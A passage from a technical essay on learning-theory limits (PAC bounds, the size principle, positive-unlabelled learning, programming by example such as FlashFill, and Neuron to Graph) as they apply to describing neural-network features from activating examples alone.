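If descriptions can use "or" without limit, the narrowest guess becomes too narrow, because H may then contain every finite set of contexts, as in Gold's theorem. H is intersection-closed, but the closure of a sample is the sample itself. A describer that sees 40 of the 200 activating contexts would return those 40 as its narrowest guess, with perfect precision but a recall of 0.20 on the corpus and close to zero on new text.

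The other sets in the version space don't help either. For any context the describer hasn't seen, each set that fits the sample and includes that context has a counterpart that differs only in leaving it out. So exactly half of the sets that fit the sample include any given unseen context, and the examples alone give no reason to expect activation on one unseen context more than on another.

To go beyond its examples, a describer therefore needs an *inductive bias*, a reason other than the data to favour certain descriptions. The artint.info textbook distinguishes two kinds. A language bias leaves some descriptions out of H, as when only conjunctions are allowed. A preference bias keeps them all but favours some over others, as when a learner that could build any decision tree prefers small ones. In practice, a describer with a language bias must decide how much use of "or" it can allow.

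### How many random positives are enough

Gold required the learner to settle on exactly the right description. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, set a standard that a finite sample can meet. The learner receives positive examples drawn at random from an unknown distribution over the target. With high probability, its guess must cover nothing outside the target and miss only a small share of the positives, weighted by how often they occur. Valiant called this *one-sided error*. If the examples are drawn uniformly from A, this standard means precision of 1 and recall close to 1.

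This work founded the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The usual PAC model draws labelled examples from all inputs and tolerates errors in both directions, but the algorithm above for conjunctions ignores the negatives anyway. The University of Oxford's *Probably Approximately Correct Learning*, a set of lecture notes, proves that this algorithm succeeds with m random examples if

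m ≥ (2n/ε)(ln 2n + ln 1/δ)

where n is the number of Boolean attributes, ε is the error allowed and δ is the probability of failure.

In the proof, one of the 2n conditions in the first guess counts as harmful if a random example has a probability of at least ε/2n of being a positive that violates it. A harmful condition remains after m examples with probability at most (1 − ε/2n)^m, which is less than exp(−mε/2n). There are at most 2n such conditions, so the probability that any of them remains is at most 2n·exp(−mε/2n), and the bound on m makes this no larger than δ. If none remains, each unnecessary condition still in the guess adds less than ε/2n to the error, so the total error is less than ε.

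With ten attributes and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is 400 × 5.99, or about 2,400 examples.

The theorem applies to any distribution of examples, including one that draws only from A. All 2,400 examples are then positive, and the error is 1 − recall. If the researcher instead drew 2,400 contexts at random from the whole corpus, only one or two would activate a feature that is active on 0.064% of contexts. The theorem would still hold, but it would be useless, because a description that covers nothing would have an error of only 0.00064.

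The true requirement is lower. In a survey of the field, Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives a more general bound for any finite class:

m = (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln 1/δ)

There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conjunctions of ten attributes, since each attribute can be required, forbidden or ignored. Considering only these conjunctions reduces the number of examples needed to about 280, for a 95% chance of ruling out every description with an error of 5% or more. Lecture slides from VUB, a university in Brussels, credit David Haussler with the corresponding result for version spaces, which are the sets of descriptions consistent with the examples. After m examples, the probability that any description with an error of ε or more is still in the version space is less than |H|·exp(−εm), where |H| is the number of descriptions considered.

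This means that 280 random draws from A give 95% confidence that every surviving conjunction has recall above 0.95. That includes "any text", whose recall is always perfect. Only the narrowest survivor also has guaranteed precision. With the 40 snippets that Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer, the same formula guarantees recall of only about 0.65, even if the snippets were uniform draws from A and the description only had to be a conjunction of ten attributes. These are worst-case figures, and a learner will often do better.

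*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proved that the closure algorithm, which ignores negatives, always achieves the best possible error bound for intersection-closed classes, up to a constant factor. A learner that also used the negatives in a random sample could therefore improve on its worst case by at most a constant factor. For such a class, the main danger is that A lies outside it.

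### The price of alternatives

Valiant showed that positive examples alone are enough to learn some descriptions that contain "or", such as k-CNF descriptions. A k-CNF description joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins at most k alternatives with "or". D2 has this form with k = 2, since it requires that the word is "stop" and that the previous word is "don't" or "won't". The learner starts with every possible clause and deletes those that a positive example violates, just as it did with single conditions.

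This also takes care of some features that respond to unrelated things. "A month, or 'stop' after a negation" is equivalent to "a month or 'stop', *and* a month or a word after a negation". Servedio notes that any description joining k conjunctions with "or" can be rewritten as a k-CNF in this way. But the number of possible clauses grows quickly with k, and so does the number of examples needed. With ten attributes and ε = δ = 0.05 as before, the two bounds give the following figures:

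| Alternatives per clause | Clauses at the start | Examples by the Oxford method | Examples by Servedio's bound |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20 | 2,400 | 280 |
| 2 | 400 | 72,000 | 5,600 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 1.9 million | 111,000 |

A feature that activates in 200 contexts can't supply thousands of distinct positives, although a larger corpus might.

The learner may have to output a k-CNF even when a simpler description is correct. If its guess must be k conjunctions joined by "or", positive examples are no longer enough in general. In *A learning algorithm for monotone k-term DNF*, Ohguro and Maruoka give an efficient algorithm that learns such descriptions from positives alone, with only one-sided errors, when no attribute is negated and the examples come from a uniform distribution. They note that the same class is not learnable if the distribution can be arbitrary. One obstacle is that the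 class isn't closed under intersection. For k = 2, the overlap of "a or b" with "c or d" needs four conjunctions (a and c, a and d, b and c, b and d), which is over the limit.

Valiant's method for an unlimited number of conjunctions uses an oracle in addition to positive examples. The learner can query the oracle to find out whether a given input is an example. Starting from a positive example, the learner drops one attribute at a time and checks whether the remaining ones still guarantee membership. The attributes it can't drop form one conjunction of the target description. The learner repeats the process whenever it finds a positive example that its guess doesn't cover. Running the model on edited contexts could play a similar role to the oracle when the target is a feature.

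A more modest goal is to see at least one example of each kind of text that activates the feature. Valiant works this out for an urn of marbles of S different types. After 2h(S + ln h) random draws, the types not yet seen together make up less than 1/h of the urn, with a failure probability below 1/h. If a feature responds to ten unrelated kinds of text and h is 20, about 520 random positives are enough, however common or rare each kind is. An explainer that reads 40 snippets could easily miss a kind. One that makes up 5% of the activating contexts has a 13% chance of being absent from 40 random draws, and one that makes up 1% has a 67% chance.

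### Which classes allow one-sided learning

Natarajan (1989), in *Some Results on Learning*, determined exactly when a manageable number of random positives is enough for Valiant's one-sided standard, leaving computing time aside. The class has to meet two conditions:

1. It is intersection-closed, counting the empty set as a description.
2. For inputs of length up to n, the logarithm of the number of different descriptions grows no faster than a polynomial in n.

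The closure algorithm shows that the two conditions are sufficient. The first is also necessary. If the overlap of two descriptions is not in the class and all the examples come from that overlap, either description could be the target, so a guess that is never too broad has to lie inside both. If the permitted error is small enough, the guess also has to cover the entire overlap. It must then be the overlap itself, which the class doesn't contain.

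Unlimited "or" meets the first condition but fails the second, because there are far too many sets of inputs. For the roughly 10⁸⁰ English phrases of at most 20 words, the problem is the first condition. If each phrase has a fixed meaning, Servedio's bound implies that about 3,700 random positives would ensure, with 95% confidence, that every phrase that fits them has a recall of at least 0.95. But the class is almost certainly not intersection-closed, since joining two 15-word phrases with "and" takes 31 words. An explainer could be left with several narrowest phrases and no way to tell from the positives which are too broad. Raising the word limit would not help, because the same problem would arise with longer phrases.

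### What random sampling contributes

All these sample sizes assume random examples, and a helpful teacher could teach a description with far fewer. Natarajan proves that in an intersection-closed class, every non-empty description is the closure of some set of at most log₂|H| examples, which is 15 for conjunctions of ten attributes. Two examples are enough for a conjunction if they agree on the attributes it requires and differ on all the others. But the teacher would need to know the correct description to pick them.

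Valiant points out that even a large set of positive examples can't reliably determine a single conjunction if the examples are chosen arbitrarily. In the "stop" example, six random draws from A are enough for a 95% chance of seeing "won't stop", which makes up 40% of the activating contexts. But if "don't stop" activates the feature more strongly, even the top 100 contexts might not include "won't stop".

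If the examples are sampled at random, whatever the describer hasn't seen is probably rare in the distribution that supplied them, though not necessarily in others. Servedio explains that the PAC model tests a guess on the same distribution the learner trained on because experience may be of no use in a different environment.

The sampling doesn't have to be uniform, because Valiant's guarantee holds for any distribution over the target. For example, a researcher could sample weakly activating contexts more often so that unusual ones turn up sooner. The guarantee would then apply to recall weighted the same way, and recall on A as a whole could be higher or lower. Similarly, a random sample of news articles supports a claim about recall on news, but not on computer code.

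## Choosing the likeliest description without negative examples

Positive examples can't rule out D3, D4 or D5, but they can make these descriptions very unlikely. A Bayesian learner calculates how probable the examples would be under each description and favours the descriptions that make them most probable. This can replace negative examples, but only if the learner is right about how the positive ones were chosen.

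### The size principle

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a description h after a set of examples X:

p(h | X) ∝ p(X | h) p(h)

The prior, p(h), is the plausibility of h before any examples. The likelihood, p(X | h), is the probability of getting these examples if h is correct. Assume that each example is an independent random draw from A, with every member equally likely. If h is correct, A has |h| members, so each draw produces a given context with probability 1/|h|. For n examples that h covers,

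p(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

and the likelihood is zero if h fails to cover any of them. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, call this the *size principle*. Among descriptions that fit, the smaller ones have a higher likelihood, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

In the "stop" example, D2 covers 200 contexts and D3 covers 500. Ten random positives therefore favour D2 over D3 by (500/200)¹⁰, or about 9,500 to 1, and over D4 by 25¹⁰, or about 10¹⁴ to 1. The first "won't stop" rules out D1.

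Random positives quickly expose a description that is far too broad, but it can take many of them to expose one that is only slightly too broad. If h covers all of A, then |A|/|h| is its precision, so each random positive multiplies the odds against h by 1/precision. That factor is 2.5 for D3, but only 1.05 for a description with a precision of 0.95. In the second case, 40 random positives give odds of just 8 to 1 against the description, and reaching 100 to 1 takes 90.

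The prior matters most when examples are few. A describer might find "after a negation" (D3) a more natural idea than "after 'don't' or 'won't'" (D2), and start out thinking it ten times as plausible. Three random positive examples would reverse that preference. But the describer still needs a prior. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if every possible set starts out equally plausible, the likeliest description is just a list of the examples.

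### Learning a word from three Dalmatians

Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people reason this way. They showed 22 adults photographs of objects labelled with invented words such as "fep", then asked them to pick out the other feps from 24 test photographs. The objects were animals, vegetables and vehicles. Participants saw either one example, such as a Dalmatian, or three. The three examples could be Dalmatians, different breeds of dog, or different animals, with matching sets for the vegetables and vehicles.

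After seeing one Dalmatian, participants extended the word to other dogs. Averaged over the three kinds of object, they chose 96% of the closest matches (other Dalmatians), 76% of the "dog"-level matches, and 9% of the "animal"-level matches. After three Dalmatians, they chose only 16% of the "dog"-level matches. The two extra Dalmatians didn't contradict "dog", so a learner who only eliminates descriptions would have had no reason to change. After three different dogs, participants chose 91% of the "dog"-level matches but only 4% of the "animal"-level matches.

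A Bayesian model using the size principle predicted these choices with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation rose to 0.99 when Xu and Tenenbaum gave everyday categories such as "dog" a higher prior, though they set the strength of that preference to fit the data. They also found that young children narrowed a word's meaning after seeing three similar objects, but not after hearing one object named three times. Similarly, 30 copies of the same song lyric with "don't stop" in a corpus are not 30 independent draws from A, and a describer who counts them as such will be overconfident.

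### Strong and weak sampling

The likelihood above assumes *strong sampling*, in which the examples are drawn from the set itself. Under *weak sampling*, someone picks inputs without regard to the set and then finds out whether each one belongs. The chance of picking a particular input then doesn't depend on which description is correct, so every description that fits the examples has the same likelihood, and the preference for smaller descriptions disappears.

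For instance, a researcher might type ten contexts containing "don't stop" or "won't stop" and find that the feature activates on all of them. This is no evidence that the feature doesn't activate on "can't stop", because the researcher never tried it.

To predict whether a new context activates the feature, the learner adds the probabilities of the descriptions that cover that context. The table gives this probability for "can't stop", assuming that D2 to D5 are equally plausible at first and that at least one example contains "won't stop".

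| Positives seen | Strong sampling | Weak sampling |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 31% | 75% |
| 3 | 6% | 75% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 75% |

The examples could be identical in the two columns. Only the way they arose differs.

A corpus search can count as strong sampling even though nobody assembled the corpus with the feature in mind. If a researcher runs the model over the corpus and keeps a random selection of the activating contexts, the selection is a random sample of A.

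People seem to be sensitive to this difference. In another experiment that Xu and Tenenbaum describe, an experimenter pointed to three similar objects and called each one a fep. In a second condition, the experimenter named only the first object and offered a sticker for finding two more feps. Children played safe by choosing objects like the first, so they had much the same three examples. Both adults and preschoolers applied the word more narrowly when the experimenter had chosen the examples than when they had chosen them themselves. However, Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when told explicitly that the examples came from the set, but not consistently.

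### Confidence in the wrong description

Labelling pipelines often show the explainer only the strongest activations, which is neither strong nor weak sampling. If the 20 strongest contexts for the "stop" feature all contain "don't", the size principle favours D1 over D2 by (200/120)²⁰, or about 27,000 to 1. Another 20 examples selected the same way raise the ratio to about 750 million to 1. Adding examples therefore increases confidence in a description that misses 40% of A.

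It is a mistake to treat the examples as random draws from D2. If they were, the chance that all 20 would contain "don't" would be about 1 in 27,000, as calculated.

A describer who took the selection into account would conclude much less. Suppose they think activation strength depends on the word before "stop", and that "don't" and "won't" are equally likely to produce the stronger activation. If D2 is correct, there is about an even chance that the 20 strongest contexts all contain "don't". The examples therefore favour D1 by only about 2 to 1, and more examples from the top of the ranking would hardly change that. To account for the selection properly, the describer needs a view about how strength varies within A, which the strongest examples alone do not provide.

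### Absence as evidence in language learning

Linguists have argued for decades about whether children can learn from what they don't hear. English speakers can include or omit "that" in "Who do you think (that) Sarah will hire?" but must omit it in "Who do you think will win?" A child who decides the word is always optional has a rule that is too broad, and no correct sentence will ever contradict it. Linguists call such puzzles *Baker's paradox*, after work by C. L. Baker in 1979. One textbook concluded that children must be born with the constraint, because only negative examples could teach it.

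Under the subset principle, a child always adopts the narrowest rule that fits, and so never has to give up a rule for being too broad. But the principle is too restrictive when examples are few. After one Dalmatian, it would allow only other Dalmatians, whereas the adults usually accepted other kinds of dog too. Xu and Tenenbaum treat the size principle as a softer version of the same policy. With enough random examples, it also always selects the narrowest description that fits.

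Another answer is *indirect negative evidence*, the inference that a form is probably not allowed if it never turns up. *'Ideal learning' of natural language* (Chater and Vitányi, 2007) gives the example of a child who has heard "went" many times and "goed" never. If "goed" were correct, the child would surely have heard it by now. The size principle is a precise form of this inference. If D3 were the correct description of the "stop" feature, 300 of its 500 contexts would contain some other negated auxiliary. The chance of missing all of these in ten random draws is (200/500)¹⁰, or 1 in 9,500, the same odds calculated earlier.

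In Gold's setting, the absence of a form is not evidence against it, because "goed" could first appear after a billion uses of "went". Learning from absence therefore requires an assumption about how examples are produced. In 1969, James Horning assumed that each sentence is drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution. His grammars were probabilistic, so each one specified how often its sentences should appear as well as which sentences were possible. If a form should be common under a grammar, that grammar becomes less credible with each sentence that lacks the form.

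This also explains how Horning's result fits with the finding by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas that random draws do not make an unidentifiable class learnable. They allowed any distribution over the target, including one that makes the most informative examples extremely rare. Horning's learner considers only distributions that its grammars can generate. The size principle makes an even stronger assumption, that every member of A is equally likely.

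Chater and Vitányi object that real sentences are not independent, because each one depends on what came before. This matters less for features, since a researcher can draw activating contexts at random from across a corpus.

### Learning by prediction

Chater and Vitányi replace independence with a much weaker assumption, that the whole stream of language comes from a computer program supplied with random coin flips. Sentences can depend on each other in any way a program can produce. Their ideal learner gives every possible program a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where l is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. It predicts each new word by combining the predictions of all programs that fit the stream so far.

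Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for the process that actually generates the stream. Chater and Vitányi prove that the learner's overgeneralisation is limited:

Σⱼ ⟨Δⱼ⟩ ≤ K / ln 2

Here ⟨Δⱼ⟩ is the expected probability that the learner assigns to ungrammatical continuations at word j. The sum is finite even though the stream of words is endless, so the average error per word must fall to zero. If K were 1,000 bits, the sum could not exceed about 1,440, an average of less than 0.15% per word over a million words.

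The proof treats prediction as compression. The learner's mixture includes the true process with a weight of at least 2⁻ᴷ, so encoding the stream with the mixture takes at most K extra bits on average, however long the stream is. Each time the learner assigns a probability Δ to words that can't occur, it uses at least log₂(1/(1 − Δ)) extra bits. The K-bit limit therefore restricts how much probability the learner can assign to impossible words over the whole stream.

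The result avoids Gold's conclusion by changing both the examples and the goal. The stream has to come from a computable random process, and the learner only has to succeed on average, so an adversary can't tailor the stream to the learner's guesses. The learner also needs to predict well rather than identify the language exactly. It may classify infinitely many sentences differently from its teachers, as long as people hardly ever say them. For a feature, the corresponding guarantee would cover the kinds of contexts in the corpus, but it would provide little assurance about an unusual context that a researcher writes as a test.

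No computer can run this learner, because its predictions are uncomputable. The theorem also doesn't give the number of sentences needed to learn a particular construction. Hsu, Chater and Vitanyi (2013) argue in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* that the approach can be scaled down to individual constructions. *Acquisition and Evolution of Natural Language* describes a model guided by simplicity that learns partly irregular patterns in a rudimentary language from positive examples alone.

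### Description length as a prior

The same preference for brevity can supply the prior for a feature. If a description takes L(h) bits to write down, let p(h) be proportional to 2⁻ᴸ⁽ʰ⁾. The likeliest description is then the one that minimises

L(h) + n log₂|h|

The first term is the amount of information needed to state the description. The second is the amount needed to specify n examples once the description has narrowed down where they can be. A broad description usually takes little information to state, but each example then takes a lot to specify.

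The table applies this to random positives from the "stop" feature, again assuming they include "won't stop". The number of bits needed to state each of D2 to D5 is invented. The description in the last row just lists the examples, at 18.3 bits each.

| Description | Bits to state it | Total, 3 examples | Total, 10 examples | Total, 40 examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| D5: any text | 5 | 60 | 188 | 735 |
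| D4: any "stop" | 15 | **52** | 138 | 507 |
| D3: after any negated auxiliary | 30 | 57 | 120 | 389 |
| D2: after "don't" or "won't" | 40 | 63 | **116** | **346** |
| List of the examples | 18.3 each | 60 | 216 | 943 |

With three examples, the best choice is "any 'stop'", which is far too broad. D2 takes 10 more bits to state than D3 but saves 1.3 bits per example, so it becomes the better choice of the two at the eighth example. A describer who strongly prefers short phrases can therefore choose a description that is too broad even if the examples are random, and will need more examples to correct the mistake.

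Minimizing description length also handles exceptions well, which the narrowest-first learner couldn't do in Gold's setting. Suppose "any 'stop'" is correct and one of its 5,000 contexts hasn't appeared yet. Excluding that context would save only 0.0003 bits per example, while naming it takes about 12 bits. The exception would shorten the total description only after about 43,000 random draws, and by then the context would almost certainly have appeared. If it still hadn't, the exception would probably be real. Vitányi and Chater, in *Identification of probabilities*, likewise conclude that learners can acquire exceptions from positive data.

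Muggleton, in *Learning from Positive Data* (1996), derived the same trade-off for learning logical rules:

ln p(H | E) = m ln(1/g(H)) − sz(H) + constant

where m is the number of examples, g(H) is the probability that a random input satisfies the hypothesis H, and sz(H) is its size, defined as −ln p(H). His learner knows both the prior over hypotheses and the distribution of inputs. The second requirement is easy to meet for features, since a researcher can use the corpus as the distribution.

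Muggleton bounded the expected error after m positive examples by (2.33 + 2 ln m)/m, under a particular prior and for targets that cover at most half of all inputs. For a mixture of positive and negative examples, the bound is (1.51 + 2 ln m)/m. At m = 40, the bounds are 24% and 22%, so going without negatives appears to add very little error.

The comparison is less encouraging for a rare feature, because this error counts mistakes over all inputs. For the "stop" feature, a description that covers nothing has an error of only 0.064%, and the bound for positive examples doesn't fall below that until m exceeds 36,000. Muggleton also tested a program called Progol on an animal taxonomy, illegal chess positions and a small English grammar. With positives alone, Progol needed fewer examples than with a mixture for the taxonomy and the grammar, but more for the chess positions. These experiments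 don't settle how the two compare for rare features. In the grammar task, only about 4 in 10,000 random sentences were grammatical, which is about as rare as features are, but he adjusted the distribution so that half of them were.

### Adding unlabelled text

To estimate g(H), Progol generated random inputs and counted how many satisfied the hypothesis, without needing to know whether they belonged to the target. A researcher can therefore use unlabelled inputs to detect that a description is too broad. For example, D3 covers 500 contexts but the feature activates in only 200, so the researcher can tell from these two counts alone that D3 is too broad.

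*Positive-unlabelled learning* develops this idea. The learner has some known positives and a larger collection of inputs that could be either positive or negative. Elkan and Noto, in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2008), assume that the known positives are a random selection of all positives. Every positive then has the same chance c of carrying a label, so

p(labelled | x) = c · p(positive | x)

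One can train an ordinary classifier to separate labelled from unlabelled inputs. Elkan and Noto showed that its predicted probabilities differ from the correct ones only by the constant factor c.

Suppose an explainer receives 40 random contexts from the 200 that activate the "stop" feature, so c = 0.2. Of the contexts with "don't stop" or "won't stop", 20% are labeled, and dividing by c gives an activation probability of 1. None of the 300 contexts with another negated auxiliary is labeled, which gives a probability of 0, so the explainer has recovered D2.

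If the 40 contexts are instead the strongest and all contain "don't", a third of the "don't stop" contexts are labelled and none of the "won't stop" contexts are. Dividing by 0.2 gives "don't stop" an impossible probability of 1.67, so the researcher can at least tell that the selection wasn't random. But a researcher who estimates c from the labelled examples will get one third, which makes the probabilities 1 for "don't stop" and 0 for "won't stop", and D1 looks perfect.

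Selection of this kind also affects most positive-unlabelled data in other fields, according to *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018), for instance because people label the more obvious positives. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk study how to check for this bias in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, Bekker and Davis (2018) let the chance that an input is labelled depend on some of its attributes, as long as the selection is random among inputs that share them.

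Feature researchers are better placed than most to correct for uneven sampling, because they wrote the selection rule and know the activation strength of every context. If they sample strong activations four times as often as weak ones, they can give each weak example four times the weight to get an estimate for A as a whole. This only works if every activating context has some chance of selection. If the pipeline takes only the top 20 contexts and "won't stop" is never among them, reweighting can't account for it.

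## Programming by example, and patterns built from activating text

Programming by example also has to work with very little data. A spreadsheet user completes a row or two by hand, and the software writes a program to do the rest. *Learning Repetitive Text-editing Procedures with SMARTedit* explains that a richer programming language requires more examples to identify the right program, but few users will provide even tens of them. Some systems still manage with one or two, partly because an example of a program's output carries more information than an example of an input that activates a feature.

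### FlashFill

FlashFill, a feature that Microsoft added to Excel in 2013, completes a column after the user has typed one or two entries. Gulwani (2011) described the method in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* after studying online help forums, where people mostly explained what they wanted by giving examples.

The software searches for a program in a small language designed for editing text. Each program joins pieces that are either fixed text or parts of the input. To extract part of the input, the program specifies a start and an end position. It can find each position by counting characters from either end of the input, or by looking for a place where one pattern ends and another begins, such as the first place where a digit follows a hyphen. The patterns are sequences of tokens such as "one or more digits" or "a hyphen". A program can also repeat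 a step, or do different things depending on how often a pattern occurs in the input.

Suppose a cell contains the phone number "425-706-7709" and the user types "706" beside it. Many programs produce this output. The first five in the table come from *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012), and the last two use other parts of the same language. The right-hand column shows each program's output for another phone number, "1-425-882-8080".

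| Program that turns "425-706-7709" into "706" | Output for "1-425-882-8080" |
|---|---|
| Second number | 425 |
| Second-to-last run of letters or digits | 882 |
| Everything between the first and last hyphens | 425-882 |
| First number with a hyphen on each side | 425 |
| First number that follows a number and a hyphen | 425 |
| Characters 5 to 7 | 5-8 |
| Always "706" | 706 |

If the user enters "882" for the new number, this extra pair eliminates six of the seven programs in the table. Some programs not in the table, such as "second-to-last run of digits", still fit both pairs.

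### Storing every program that fits

FlashFill keeps every program that fits the examples, a set called the version space. Mayer, Soares and colleagues report in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* that a typical session can leave up to 10³⁰ programs, too many to list.

*Version space algebra* solves this by building a large version space out of small ones. *Programming by Demonstration Using Version Space Algebra* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, 2003) applied it in SMARTedit, which learned text-editing procedures from as few as one or two examples. Suppose 50 ways of specifying the start position and 40 ways of specifying the end fit an example. Any start works with any end, so 90 stored items represent 2,000 programs.

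A similar saving applies to joining pieces. A 12-character output can be cut into consecutive pieces in 2,048 ways, but there are only 78 possible pieces. FlashFill works out how to produce each piece once and stores the results in a graph, where every path from the start of the output to its end represents a set of programs. For a new example, it builds another graph and keeps only the programs common to both. In Gulwani's tests on more than 100 tasks, this took less than 0.1 seconds on average, and no task needed more than four rounds of interaction.

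The patterns can't contain "or", because Gulwani's method couldn't search them efficiently if they did. Programs regain some of the lost flexibility by handling different kinds of input separately, such as dates with slashes and dates with hyphens. But a program with a separate case for every example would fit any set of examples without generalising to new inputs, just like a description with unlimited "or". To avoid this, FlashFill starts with one case per example and merges cases that a single program can handle, aiming for as few as possible.

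### A ranking that favours general programs

To fill in the column, FlashFill must choose one of the surviving programs. Gulwani's method ranks programs with fewer parts higher. It also ranks copying text from the input above inserting fixed text, and finding a position by its surroundings above counting characters, so "always '706'" and "characters 5 to 7" rank low. If two tokens fit equally well, the more general one ranks higher, so "letters or digits" ranks above "digits".

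This is almost the reverse of the narrowest-first policy that works for sets. It is reasonable here because a program that is too general will often produce a wrong entry somewhere in the column. The user can then correct the entry, which gives FlashFill another example. An explainer that reads only activating text gets no such correction when its description is too broad.

Users can miss wrong entries. Mayer and colleagues quote John Walkenbach, who writes Excel textbooks, warning that most of the extracted data will be fine but "there might be exceptions that you don't notice".

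### What an output rules out

Let f be the function the user wants. The pair (x, y) shows that f(x) = y, which rules out every other output for x. By entering "882", the user tells FlashFill that "425", "425-882", "5-8" and "706" are wrong. By contrast, a positive example x of a set A shows only that x belongs to A, so it is consistent with every description that covers x, including "any text".

Angluin's condition makes the difference precise. We can treat a function as the set of its input-output pairs. If two functions are defined on every input and differ somewhere, each contains a pair that the other lacks, so neither is a subset of the other. The empty set is therefore a tell-tale set for every function in a class of such functions. Lau's thesis, *Programming by demonstration*, extended Mitchell's version spaces from concepts that sort inputs into yes and no to functions with complex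 outputs.

The advantage is smaller if the correct function has no output for some inputs. Suppose the user wants the area code from cells that contain a phone number, and nothing from cells that contain a date. A program that takes the first number in any cell will fit every phone number example the user completes. Only a date whose output the user deliberately left blank shows that the program is too broad.

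A feature's activation is also a function, since it assigns a number to every context. The usual pipeline discards this advantage by showing the explainer only contexts with high values.

The snippets still contain some negative information, because if one token of 32 is marked, the feature was inactive on the other 31. But these tokens will rarely include the useful cases. In the invented corpus, about 1.5% of contexts contain a "stop" but do not activate the feature. If non-activating uses of "stop" appeared at the same rate in activating snippets, 40 snippets would contain about 0.6 of them on average.

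### Six slashes instead of "pictures"

FlashFill learns conditions that determine which case of a program applies, and each condition describes a set of inputs. It learns a condition from both inputs that should meet it and inputs that should not, but it can still learn the wrong one.

One of Gulwani's colleagues, Ben Zorn, had a list of web links with the number of visits to each. He wanted to copy the number for links in a "pictures" directory and put 0 for the others. FlashFill had no token for "pictures", so the correct condition was outside its description class. It still filled in the column correctly by using the number of slashes, because the picture links all had six and the other links had fewer.

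This worked for Zorn's list, but "/um/people/sumitg/pubs/2010/talk.html" also has six slashes, and FlashFill would have counted it as a picture. The spreadsheet included negatives, but none of its rows could reveal the mistake. Similarly, a feature description can fit every context in a corpus and fail on a new one.

### Learning a pattern from highlighted text

Learning a pattern that picks out pieces of text is closer to describing a feature. FlashExtract, one of the systems that Mayer and colleagues worked with, does this for documents. The user highlights a few pieces of text, and FlashExtract learns a program that highlights the rest. (PADS, which Gulwani and colleagues mention, infers the format of whole data files, also with some annotation from the user.)

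Highlighting correct pieces of text can't reveal that a pattern is too broad, so FlashExtract limits breadth in other ways. The language for its extraction programs excludes arbitrary combinations of "and" and "or", and it uses a ranking to choose among the programs that fit the examples. The user can then see every match in the document and click on a wrong one to make it a negative example.

LAPIS, an older text editor that learns patterns from positive and negative examples, also helps users spot incorrect matches. It describes each match by a list of yes-or-no properties, measures how far each match is from the median, and points out the most unusual ones.

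A researcher could do the same with the texts that a feature description covers, but this might fail if the description is much too broad. In the "stop" example, 96% of the contexts that D4 covers are wrong, so the unusual matches could well be the correct ones.

### Distinguishing inputs

Software can also look for the most useful question to ask. Mayer and colleagues summarise a method from *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) in which the software finds two programs that both fit the examples, and a *distinguishing input* for which they give different outputs. An oracle, meaning any reliable source of correct answers, then supplies the right output, which eliminates at least one of the two programs. The process can continue until no distinguishing input exists and all the remaining programs behave identically.

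Jha and colleagues used the method to write programs that manipulate bits and to work out what deliberately obscured programs do. An obscured program can be its own oracle, because running it shows the correct output. A neural network can also be its own oracle. Running it on "I can't stop" is enough to choose between D2 and D3.

A question about a feature is less informative than a question about a function, because its answer can only be yes or no. The seven phone-number programs gave five different outputs for "1-425-882-8080", so choosing any one of those outputs as correct would have eliminated at least four programs.

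Gulwani argued that spreadsheet users don't need invented inputs. In one forum thread, a user wanted to extract phone numbers such as "865-001-0020" from longer strings. The expert's solution looked for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters. Requiring digits, or requiring the number to begin with 865, would have given the same results on the user's data. FlashFill therefore runs the programs that fit the user's examples only on rows already in the spreadsheet, and highlights those where the outputs differ.

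For features, the equivalent would be to look for disagreements only within the corpus. This is enough to predict activations on similar text. To learn how a feature responds to unusual prompts, a researcher would also have to test contexts outside the corpus.

### Testing clarification questions on users

Mayer and colleagues built two ways of resolving ambiguity into an interface called FlashProg. The first lets users browse the programs that fit the examples, paraphrased in English, and replace any part with an alternative. The second compares the top-ranked program with up to ten alternatives, finds the first place where two of them would highlight different text, and prompts the user to choose the right highlight. If the user answers "nothing", both highlights become negative examples.

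In one example, a user extracts authors' names from a bibliography. The system asks whether an entry should read "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards", and whether to include the word "and". After two rounds of questions, it produces a correct program.

The researchers tested the interface on 29 people aged 19 to 34, with between zero and almost 20 years of programming experience. Participants extracted data from a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a log from bioinformatics experiments. The researchers compared a basic interface with versions that added either program browsing or questions. They checked 31 values, chosen in advance because these values required attention, and did not tell participants about their mistakes.

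Both additions significantly reduced errors without affecting how long the tasks took. Participants never needed more than five rounds of questions to extract a field. They slightly preferred the questions to the program browser, which surprised the researchers because earlier users had asked to see the programs. Mayer and colleagues think participants preferred the questions because they draw attention to possible mistakes, whereas the browser helps only after the user has noticed one.

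This is good evidence that asking about disagreements helps, although the benefit may be smaller for values the researchers didn't pick out as tricky. Asking such questions about features should be even easier, because the model can answer them without taking up anyone's time.

### Neuron to Graph

Neuron to Graph (N2G) applies a similar idea to neurons. It starts with activating text, edits it, and measures how the activation changes. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, began with the 20 texts that activated each neuron most strongly and used half of them to build a pattern, in four steps:

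1. Find the token with the highest activation and delete everything else. Restore the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation is at least half its original value.
2. Replace each remaining token with a meaningless padding token. The importance of the token is 1 − a′/a, where a is the activation before the replacement and a′ is the activation after it.
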